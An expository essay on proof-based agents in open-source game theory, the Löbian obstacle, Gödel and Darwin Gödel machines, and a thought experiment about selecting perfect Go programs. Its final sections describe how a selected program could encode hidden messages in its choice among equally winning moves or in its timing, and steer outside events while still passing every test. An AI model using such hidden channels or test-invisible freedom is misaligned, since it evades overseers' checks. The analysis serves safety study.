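A FairBot with no limit on proof length never finishes its search against DefectBot, so LaVictoire and colleagues gave their programs an oracle that determines whether a proof exists. A program that runs on a real computer must stop searching at some proof length k. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with this limit.

Löb's theorem alone doesn't tell us what two DupocBots do, because the proof it guarantees might have more than k symbols. In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version that keeps track of lengths. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use it in roughly this form. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose S proves the following for every k above some threshold:

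If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k).

Then p(k) does have a proof of at most k symbols for every k above some other, possibly higher, threshold.

For two copies of DupocBot(k), let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates. S can prove this implication from the program's text, so both copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem.

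CupodBot(k), the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, point out that CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

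Two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, while two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot seems the nicer program. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so if S is sound, it never exploits anyone. But when two CupodBots play each other, if there is a short proof that they defect, each finds it and defects, so by Critch's theorem there is such a proof.

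DupocBot cooperates with itself, but when Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what it would do, about 95% thought that its search for a proof would run out and it would defect. They usually reasoned that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the other program proves that the first program proves something, and so on forever. The actual proof avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, like the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues apply the same idea to human institutions, arguing that an organisation that trusts others only because it can't see into them should change that policy before everyone's internal workings become visible.

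### A machine-checked theory

Such arguments are easy to get wrong. The program DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone once its limit is large enough. Suppose S has a short proof that DIMCID defects. A few more lines then prove "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the first half is false. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. By Critch's theorem, there is therefore a short proof that DIMCID defects, so it does. It defects because of a spurious proof that does not depend on the opponent's behaviour.

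To catch such errors, Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their version has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models. Since Lean checks the proofs, a reader mainly has to trust ten definitions and an existing library of logic. They determined the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings in a set of twelve programs.

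One of these results settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, but an argument from this symmetry may fail because the exchange doesn't change the proof checker. A proof about cooperating might then be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about defecting, and only one of them might fit within the limit.

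Duclaux and colleagues chose a proof system that rules this out. It consists of Peano arithmetic plus two symbols for the two actions. An extra axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, but not which is which. If we exchange the two symbols throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length. The argument then goes through:

1. DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Exchanging the actions turns one of these statements into the other, so both programs find a proof or neither does.
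2. Suppose both do. Then CupodBot defects, although DupocBot has a proof that it cooperates. This can't happen if S is sound.
3. So neither finds a proof. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k, but only for proof systems with this symmetry. In a system without it, the gap that Critch and colleagues noticed would remain.

The nine unsettled pairs all involve a search that fails. One example is a program that looks for a proof in S, of at most k symbols, that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. If S is sound, the program finds no such proof and defects, so every proof in S that it defects has more than k symbols. Another program that can only search proofs of up to k symbols may therefore be unable to confirm that the first program's search fails. PrudentBot avoids a similar difficulty by using a stronger proof system. When proof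 length is limited, the outcome depends on how many symbols S needs to prove that no proof in S of up to n symbols reaches a contradiction. Nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough.

### Which programs spread

We can use program equilibrium to find which pairs of programs are stable, but not which of those pairs players would reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They used eight programs and slightly different payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and -1 for the cooperator).

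In the simulations, the population reached full cooperation from every random starting mix. Sometimes only DupocBot survived. More often, it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperates with exactly those of the eight programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. These three programs always cooperate with one another, so they earn the same. But several programs can exploit a population of CooperateBots, and one can exploit a population of TitForTatBots. None of the eight earns more against DupocBots than DupocBot does. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

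The result doesn't depend much on how the unsettled pairs turn out. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that programs don't find the doubtful proofs. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations still reached full cooperation. Adding two programs to the eight had a similarly small effect, with 97.5% of populations reaching full cooperation.

They then gave the programs less information about each other. Instead of its opponent's source code, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs that the opponent might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least α, so a higher α makes it more cautious. Transparency runs from 0, when a program gets no information about its opponent, to 1, when it is told exactly which program it faces.

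Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. When programs get information about each other's behaviour and α = 0.8, every simulated population ends in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperates fully at 0.48. The threshold is lower for less cautious programs, which have a lower α. At α = 0.5, it is 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about source-code similarity. At α = 1, programs cooperate only if they can identify their opponent exactly. Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle instead.

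Players can have some information about each other's programs and still end up with the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is true of all equilibria without randomisation if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. For example, someone who knows a program only from tests can't deter it from defecting in situations the tests don't cover.

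### Tournaments and language models

All eight programs are short, and logicians can work out what they do, but strangers' programs are harder to read. In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between programs that received each other's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave an example entry that runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates. The entry cooperates if the opponent cooperates in that run.

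*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes a tournament with 21 entries, some of them intricate. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' source code and acted at random. The winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

Acting at random is a good defence against being read. A program that runs a random opponent once learns only what the opponent did that time, and may cooperate just before the opponent defects. Random programs led the first tournament, but because the margins were small and the leaders acted at random, luck may have decided the order. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes the result as evidence that the entrants' attempts to analyse code had failed. A second tournament, in 2014, made analysis easier because its language included a safe way to run the opponent.

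Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and asked them to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't just recognising names like "tit for tat". The models did worse on programs that act at random. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their task is easier than DupocBot's, since the opponent in the test doesn't read any code.

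In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs and play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and at each stage both sides wrote a program and the two programs played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and each model saw its opponent's last program before writing its next. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when that would increase it. Each pairing played ten matches.

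The programs read each other's source code much less after the first stage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, and most ended up as variants of tit for tat, which looks only at the opponent's past moves. The language models still responded to the code they had read. GPT-4o, the judge, classified only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. So most of the reading took place between stages, when a language model could do it. The programs had little need to read code during play because they could respond to earlier rounds, which programs that meet only once can't do.

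Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner fed the average payoffs into replicator dynamics. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. These results are less encouraging than those for the eight proof-searching and simulating programs, where cooperation nearly always won.

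Glass's strategies are short texts in plain English instead of code. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether the first would share an endowment equally with the second or take everything. Each of nine strategies was paired with all nine, including itself, in both roles. Mirror, which shares if the other strategy would share with it, did best. Eight of the nine shared with it. Selfish came last, and the only strategy that shared with it was the one that always shares.

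When Mirror meets Mirror, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text, as with two FairBots. The language model chose sharing, but no theorem required it to. Glass's payoffs also favour cooperation, because receiving one share makes up for giving about five. Still, his result agrees with the formal one that programs do better when they cooperate conditionally and make this easy to see.

### Agent simulates predictor

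DupocBot benefits from being able to search through longer proofs, and one might expect this to be true of programs in general. A version of Newcomb's problem shows that it isn't. Slepnev posted it in 2011 as *Example decision theory problem*, and people usually call it "agent simulates predictor". The predictor is weaker than the agent, so the agent can work out what she has predicted:

```
def world():
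    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Suppose predictor() looks through all proofs in S of up to N symbols. It returns 1 if it finds a proof that agent() = 1, meaning the agent takes only the opaque box, and 2 otherwise. The agent is Slepnev's proof-based agent from 2010, whose proofs are limited to M symbols. M is so much larger than N that a complete record of the predictor's run fits into a proof of M symbols.

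1. The agent's search covers a proof of what predictor() returns. Suppose it returns 1. Then the agent finds that output 1 yields 1,000,000 and output 2 yields 1,001,000. By the same argument from soundness as in the original problem, it returns 2.
2. But the predictor returns 1 only if S proves that agent() = 1. Since S is sound, the agent would then return 1, which is a contradiction.
3. So the predictor returns 2, and the opaque box is empty. The agent finds that output 1 yields 0 and output 2 yields 1,000. It returns 2 and gets $1,000.

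If M is instead much smaller, so that a record of the agent's run fits into a proof of N symbols, then S has a short proof that if agent() = 1, the predictor finds this record and fills the box. The agent therefore finds that output 1 yields 1,000,000. It would return 2 only if it found a proof that output 2 yields at least as much. Since S is sound, the box would then have to be full, so the predictor would have proved that agent() = 1. That statement would be false, and a sound S cannot prove a false statement. So this agent returns 1 and gets $1,000,000.

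The more powerful agent loses $999,000 by working out the prediction. Once it has proved that the box is empty, it treats this as a fact its choice can't change, so taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. But the box is empty only because the agent reasons this way. The less powerful agent can't calculate the prediction, so it has to derive it from its own output, which gives it logical control over the box's contents.

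In the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, one participant partly defends taking both boxes. In two logical models of the problem, the agent can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent, so it may have no good reason to trust her. The agent still loses the $1,000,000, however, and the same participant finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 rather than $1,000,000.

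Choosing a policy in advance does recover it. Before the agent works out the prediction, it settles what it will do in response to each possible result. There are four policies, and we can work out what each leads to if N is large enough for the predictor to check which one the agent has chosen:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Prediction | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | one | $1,000,000 |
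| take one | take both | one | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | not one | $0 |
| take both | take both | not one | $1,000 |

An agent with the policy in the top row takes one box whatever it finds out, and the predictor can easily prove this. An agent with the policy in the second row does what the predictor expects. If there is a short proof that it takes one box, the predictor finds the proof and fills the box, and the agent takes one box. By Critch's theorem, there is such a proof. An agent with the policy in the third row does the opposite of the prediction, so the predictor can't prove that it takes one box. The agent finds the box empty, takes only that box, and gets nothing.

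The agent can still use its extra computing power. Its policy can be to use the results of long calculations wherever nobody's prediction depends on how it responds to them. But it has to choose the policy early. If it thinks for so long that it works out the prediction, or that the predictor can no longer follow its choice, it again gets only $1,000. If it stops too soon, it may not be able to prove what its policies lead to. The right moment depends on the predictor's limit N, so the programmer would have to know something about the predictors the agent will meet.

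## Can a program prove that a changed version should replace it?

All the programs discussed so far keep the same source code while they run. A program that can read its own code can usually also write a changed version and hand control to it. The program is then selecting its own replacement, and if it acts only on proofs, it needs a proof that the changed version will do better.

### The Gödel machine

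The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known program of this kind, the Gödel machine, in 2003. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), the machine starts with two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment, and a proof searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the resources each operation uses, and the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Thanks to the quine trick, the axioms also describe the machine's own initial software.

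The machine has a switch bit, which starts at 0. Setting it to 1 runs the candidate program, which can overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. Before the machine does this, it must prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

The utility of setting the bit to 1 at time t is greater than the utility of leaving it at 0.

Only one of these values will be real, so the comparison looks like the five-and-ten problem. Schmidhuber avoids spurious proofs by comparing two versions of the machine's state, one with the bit overwritten by 1 and one with it overwritten by 0. This is much like replacing agent() with a variable and, like that replacement, it does not change any copy of the machine that a predictor might be running.

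Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing to search, so the utility of leaving it there includes the value of any better program the searcher would find later. Suppose switching now has a utility of 100. If the searcher would find a program worth 110 tomorrow but the delay would lose 20, waiting is worth 90 and the target theorem is true. If tomorrow's program were worth 150, waiting would be worth 130 and the theorem would be false. Schmidhuber's "global optimality theorem" states that whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so is worth more than waiting for an alternative. "Optimal" therefore means better than waiting for anything this searcher would find, given its axioms and remaining time.

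The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. This assumption seems too weak, because the argument goes from "the machine has proved that switching is better" to "switching is better", and that step requires soundness. A machine's axioms could be consistent but misdescribe its memory chips, and the machine could then rewrite itself into something useless.

The proof searcher runs short programs that write proofs, and it gives longer ones less time. If one of these programs finds a proof in a certain number of steps, the searcher needs at most a constant multiple of that number. For a program of ten instructions, each chosen from a list of ten, the constant is on the order of ten billion. The machine can replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after proving that this is worthwhile.

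Some rewrites are easy to justify with a proof. Schmidhuber imagines an environment that gives a reward each time the machine presses a lever, and a problem solver that begins with a very long set-up phase. A short proof shows that the machine should break off the set-up and start pressing. But one can also construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove that any rewrite should be adopted, however much time it has. Even when a proof exists, it may be too long to find. These limits don't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much about improvements that nobody can prove either. But people often try out a change and adopt it without a proof.

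### Keeping the same goal

A Gödel machine could also overwrite its utility function, for example with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. Schmidhuber argues that it would first have to prove that this change is useful according to its present utility function. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that any intelligent agent has a reason to preserve its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions pursue it too.

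This argument works only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. A program that wins ten chess games a day, and gets a utility of 1 for each win, could replace its utility function with one that gives it a constant 1,000 a day. It would then have no reason to play.

- If the program scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, it expects 1,000 a day instead of 10, so it makes the replacement.
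- If it uses its present function but doesn't foresee that the replacement would change its behaviour, it expects ten wins a day either way. It might make the replacement by accident, as a side effect of something that seems to win it one more game.
- If it uses its present function and foresees that it would stop playing, it expects no wins, so it keeps the function.

For agents that learn from rewards, the ability to modify themselves is harmless if and only if, like the last of these programs, they anticipate the consequences of a rewrite and judge them by their current utility function. Such an agent would keep its goal even if the goal were bad. It must also work out what its changed version will do, which is difficult for an agent that relies on proofs.

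### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty, which became known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and must never flood the village below. It opens a gate only if it finds a proof in S that doing so is safe. It has written a new version of itself that follows the same rule but searches for proofs much faster. Can it prove that the new version will be safe?

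1. By the text of the new version, if it opens a gate, then S proves that opening this gate is safe. The old version can prove this in S.
2. To approve the new version, the old one needs to prove "if the new version opens a gate, then opening it is safe".
3. The natural way to get there is to prove "if S proves that opening this gate is safe, then it is safe", for every gate and every situation that might come up.
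4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this only in the cases where S already proves that opening the gate is safe.

The old version trusts S enough to act on any proof it finds, but it can't use that trust in a proof about another program. It could look for the proof in each case itself, but then it would be doing all the work meant for the new version. If the new version only looks at proofs up to some length, the old one could in principle check them all, but that has the same drawback. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent than it is, so the agent can't rely on predicting each of their actions.

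The Gödel machine appears to face the same obstacle. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding proofs sooner is an advantage only if the rewrites they lead to are good, and the machine can't prove in general that a rewrite is good whenever its axioms prove that it is. It would have to show that the speedup helps in some other way, perhaps by freeing time for the problem solver.

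One workaround is to give each version a slightly weaker proof system than the one before. Let S0 be S, let S1 be S0 plus the axiom that whatever S0 proves about safety is true, let S2 add the same axiom about S1, and so on. A program that uses S1 can then approve a successor that uses S0, because the added axiom allows the step that failed, from "S0 proves this is safe" to "this is safe". A program that starts with S10 can have ten generations of successors.

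However, every rewrite uses up a level, even one that only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. After ten rewrites, the program uses S0 and can't approve another version that relies on S0, even an exact copy. Each successor also accepts fewer proofs than the version before it. The programmer can start the program at a higher level, but has to decide in advance how many rewrites it will ever need.

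### Putting things off forever

Giving an agent more trust in its successors can let it put off an important task forever. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox. They use a model based on formal logic to show that simple approaches either have this problem or fail to justify obviously safe rewrites.

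Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It may put this off if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button, and it assumes that whatever its successors prove is true. Tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. Today's agent can therefore prove that some later version will press the button, so it puts the job off. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses it.

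Yudkowsky reports a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about an endless series of proof systems in which each proves the next one sound. The axioms of such systems can be true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra numbers beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each system therefore proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers, so none is sound. Such a system might prove that some version presses the button on day n, where n could only be one of the extra numbers, so that day never comes.

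### Ways round Löb's theorem

*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that there is no real obstacle, because an agent that acts on proofs in S must already believe, outside S, that S is sound, and this belief extends to proofs in S by anyone else. This seems right for a proof the agent can inspect, but an agent that hands over control has to accept proofs that nobody has found yet. A programmer could add the rule "approve any successor that acts only on proofs in S", and in the dam case this would work if S is sound. The program would no longer need a proof, because the programmer would already have decided to trust such successors. In the button case, the same rule would let each version hand the job to the next.

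A less ambitious idea is to require a proof for each change a program makes to itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that this makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system even though its code keeps changing. The approach suits properties that someone can state in advance and check for each change, such as never deleting a certain file, but it doesn't give the program a general reason to trust whatever its successors prove.

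One could also change the logic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks at standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which "the agent knows A" replaces "S proves A". Most of them include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows something also knows that she knows it, which corresponds to one of the facts behind Löb's theorem. Most also include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If a logic includes both principles and the agent can consider sentences about her own knowledge, Löb's theorem implies that she knows everything, including falsehoods.

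Ahrenbach's solution is to drop positive introspection and instead require that an agent believe something only if her beliefs don't rule out that she knows it. The stronger requirement, that she believe she knows it, would bring Löb's theorem back.

The repair seems incomplete for knowledge, because Ahrenbach keeps the principle that what an agent knows is true. With that principle, the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence" leads to a contradiction even without positive introspection. If the agent knew it, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. So she doesn't know it, and the sentence is true. But this reasoning proves the sentence, and in Ahrenbach's logics an agent knows whatever can be proved in the logic, so she does know it. The program at the dam can't use the repair either, because the counterpart of positive introspection holds for any reasonably strong S.

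### Trust without proof

In 2013, Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport use this in *Understanding Trust* (2025) to prove some basic results about updateless decision theory. By their definition, one version of an agent trusts another if the first doesn't prefer to modify the second when it has the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

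The easiest case is an agent that chooses a whole policy at once and whose utility depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same behaviour without the rewrite, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision. They want results that hold even if the agent can't predict what its later versions will do.

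An agent that chooses its response to each observation separately is more realistic, but it may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. It would then gain from a modification that made it press green both times.

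Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent's separate choices fit together. Their main theorem also assumes that the agent knows which decision rule it follows, but not what it will do as a result, and that each modification changes its response to only one observation. A modification is then worth no more than the best pair of responses to the two situations it affects. The agent expects its later self to choose the later response in that pair anyway, so it does not need to modify itself to force that choice.

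This last step relies on the strong assumption that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as if it knew which action it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They concede that the assumption almost violates their own requirement that the agent need not predict its successors. The limit on modifications also excludes most real rewrites, which affect many responses at once.

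A more realistic theorem must cover agents that are uncertain about mathematics. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction. An updateless agent again has the problem that its early probabilities are poor. They think the agent should act on what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which the predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads and may pay $100 if it lands tails. The coin may be biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the $100 depends only on what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the $100 depends on what the agent would do on average over all the practice tosses it might have seen, it should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet shown how to make an agent based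 on logical induction reason like this.

### Tests instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a self-modifying program that relies on tests instead of proof. They consider it impossible in practice, for most changes, to prove that the change is beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a coding program, or it might cause the program's language model to make more mistakes.

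Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The language model itself never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system does the following:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
2. The agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code.
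3. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other language models and on the set of tasks they hadn't evolved on:

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
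|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same language model | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

Some of the improvements were ordinary, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts and picking the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, so its gains weren't limited to SWE-bench. Much less of the gain carried over from Polyglot to SWE-bench.

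Zhang and colleagues tested two altered versions of the system, and both did worse. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, and progress soon levelled off. The other kept only the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive also allowed progress through temporary setbacks. Two of the changes leading to the best SWE-bench agent lowered the score, and a program that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

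Tests are weaker evidence than proofs, as the Polyglot result shows. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. Picking the best of many agents on a small number of tasks tends to select one that was partly lucky. The search was also slow, taking about two weeks for a single run on SWE-bench.

The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the Löbian obstacle because no agent needs to show that its successor's reasoning is sound. A fixed outer program, which the agents can't modify, runs the tests and picks the next agent to work from, so no agent decides whether its successor should replace it.

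Later systems relax some of these restrictions. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem, which also covers everything that happens after the switch. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also modify the procedure they use to make modifications, and credits this approach with gains in several domains.

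Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolation and under time limits. But they warn that if the tests don't measure a property such as safety, self-modification could worsen it with each generation while the agents' scores keep rising.

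## What would a program do if its output mattered only when it was selected?

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that score well on programming tasks, regardless of why they produce their outputs. A program could in principle pass such tests because it has worked out that people use the programs that pass, and that its use will have further effects. A 2025 thought experiment examines an extreme case of this, in which a search covers every program of a certain size and the test makes no errors.

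In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, RogerDearnaley (2025) argued for training language models on labelled examples of good behaviour instead of by reinforcement learning (rewarding what they do). A critic replied that some skills, such as mastering a new variant of Go, seem to need rewards. RogerDearnaley saw no room for good or bad behaviour in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. A commenter then described a search for perfect Go players that does leave room for such behaviour.

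### A search for perfect Go players

Suppose people have colonised the whole of a finite universe with simple, deterministic laws of physics. They can run any computation whose number of steps they can specify, and they hibernate until it finishes. They use it as follows:

1. Take every program that fits in a gigabyte as a contestant. A gigabyte is 2^33 bits, so there are about 2^(2^33) contestants, a number with 2.6 billion digits.
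2. Let all contestants play Go against each other from every arrangement of stones. The board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, each of them empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172.
3. Delete every contestant that uses more than 2^2^2^2^2^100 processor cycles on any one move.
4. For every position from which some contestant wins all its matches, delete every contestant that doesn't.
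5. Pick one of the survivors pseudorandomly, meaning by a fixed calculation whose result looks random.

The universe has to be incomparably larger than ours, since a counter for that many cycles needs 2^2^2^2^100 bits of memory.

If each contestant sees only the current position, and the rules of Go exclude draws and endless games, every position is either won or lost for the player to move. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and otherwise it is lost. A program can therefore work out which positions are won by going backwards from finished games, a method called minimax. The University of Alberta's *review interactive way to go 11-19* notes that minimax could solve any Go position in theory, but that boards of 8 × 8 or more have too many possibilities in practice.

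In the imaginary universe, this is no obstacle. A minimax program is short, so it is among the contestants. If no position may recur, a game lasts at most about 10^172 moves, with at most 362 options each time, which allows fewer than 2^(2^600) different games. The limit in step 3 is far higher than 2^2^2^100, which already exceeds that number. So the minimax program wins all its matches from every won position, and step 4 deletes any contestant that doesn't. This includes any contestant that gives up a won position, because it loses at least to the minimax program.

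Nobody would need this search to get a perfect Go player, because the minimax program alone would be enough. The search is a model for tasks where people can test programs but don't know how to write one that passes. The commenter asks whether it is safe to pick any survivor, and answers "Not clearly".

### The consequence-counting program

The commenter imagines a contestant program that has access to nearly all of its source code because it contains an interpreter for the custom language it is written in. Call this source code C. For each possible move in a given position, the program looks for statements it can prove from the assumption "C, given this position, returns this move". It then returns the move with the most provable consequences.

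Some consequences make no difference. "1 = 1" follows from every move, so it adds one to every count. The assumption implies itself, but it is very long because it quotes C. But if the search will pick this contestant as the survivor, its moves also affect the world outside the tournament, because people will watch it play and what they see will affect what they do. These effects are provable in principle because the laws of the universe are simple and deterministic. With the laws and the initial state written down, the universe is a constant program like Nesov's world2(), and S can prove things about its later states. According to the commenter, most consequences of the program's choice are effects on the outside world.

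The commenter concludes that a program that predicts its own selection will play perfectly to survive. When two moves both win, it will choose between them by their effects outside the game. It might spell out a message to the people watching, or steer the experiment's statistics to inspire a second experiment that has a bug, runs forever and never wakes anyone from hibernation.

The program's rule mentions only moves and proofs, not people, messages or hibernation. If the argument works, a program can come to act on the outside world even though nobody gave it a goal there.

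The counting rule needs some repair. Infinitely many statements follow from any assumption, so the program has to stop at some proof length. Even then, most of the statements it counts are padding. If S proves D, it also proves "D or B" for every statement B, so a single consequence with a slightly shorter proof adds an enormous number of padded ones. The move with the most consequences might then be the one with the shortest name. A more sensible version counts only statements of a fixed form, such as "at step t, cell x of the universe contains 1" or "at step t, cell x of the universe contains 0". From here on, "the consequence-counting program" means this version.

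### What a perfect test leaves open

*The Best Way to Align an LLM* is mainly about flawed tests. A learner rewarded by a rater will find and exploit any mistake that lets it score better than it should. RogerDearnaley allows a possible exception for tasks such as writing proofs, where a proof checker might have no flaws to exploit. Go is another such task, because its rules settle who has won. The consequence-counting program's wins are all real, since it doesn't exploit any error.

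The program also can't behave well in tests and differently afterwards, which is another common worry. It is deterministic, its only input is the position, and the tournament has tried every position, so it will make the same moves when people use it as it made in the tournament. But some outputs score equally well in the test, and the program can produce any of them without affecting whether it is selected.

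In a won position, the program can choose any move that keeps the win. If it has four such moves at each of 100 turns, each choice can encode two bits, for a total of 200 bits per game. That is enough for a 25-letter message at eight bits per letter. The program may have many more such moves when it is far ahead, because the margin of victory doesn't affect the test result.

In a lost position, the program can do anything. No contestant wins all its matches from there, because the minimax program beats it, so step 4 doesn't apply. A surviving program can make absurd moves, resign, or, if the tournament treats unreadable output as a loss, return a message in plain English. It can do any of this only if people later give it a lost position.

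The survivor could also send a signal to people who notice how long it takes over each move. Step 3 limits how long a contestant may take, but within that limit speed doesn't affect the test's result.

A contestant can also affect the outside even if the search doesn't pick it. It may beat an opponent that has made a mistake, which helps decide who else survives. This rarely matters, because many other contestants differ from it only in unused text and would exploit the same mistake. A contestant can also affect statistics about the tournament. It hardly changes an average over 2^(2^33) contestants, but it might set a record, such as the longest game. So it is only approximately true that a contestant's output matters only if the search picks it.

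The people running the search could remove most of this freedom by accepting only the winning move with the lowest coordinates or, in lost positions, the legal move with the lowest coordinates. Every position would then have exactly one acceptable output, so a program that chose its moves for their outside effects would be eliminated the first time it deviated.

They could also keep the original test and use the survivors only to find out which moves win. For each won position, they would list every move that some survivor makes, then play the one with the lowest coordinates. The list would contain all winning moves, since the contestants include minimax programs that try the moves in different orders. No single contestant could then influence the result. Both methods work because people can say in advance how to break ties. That is easy in Go, but harder for a task like essay writing, where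 the acceptable outputs differ in ways that matter to the reader.

### Ten survivors and three moves

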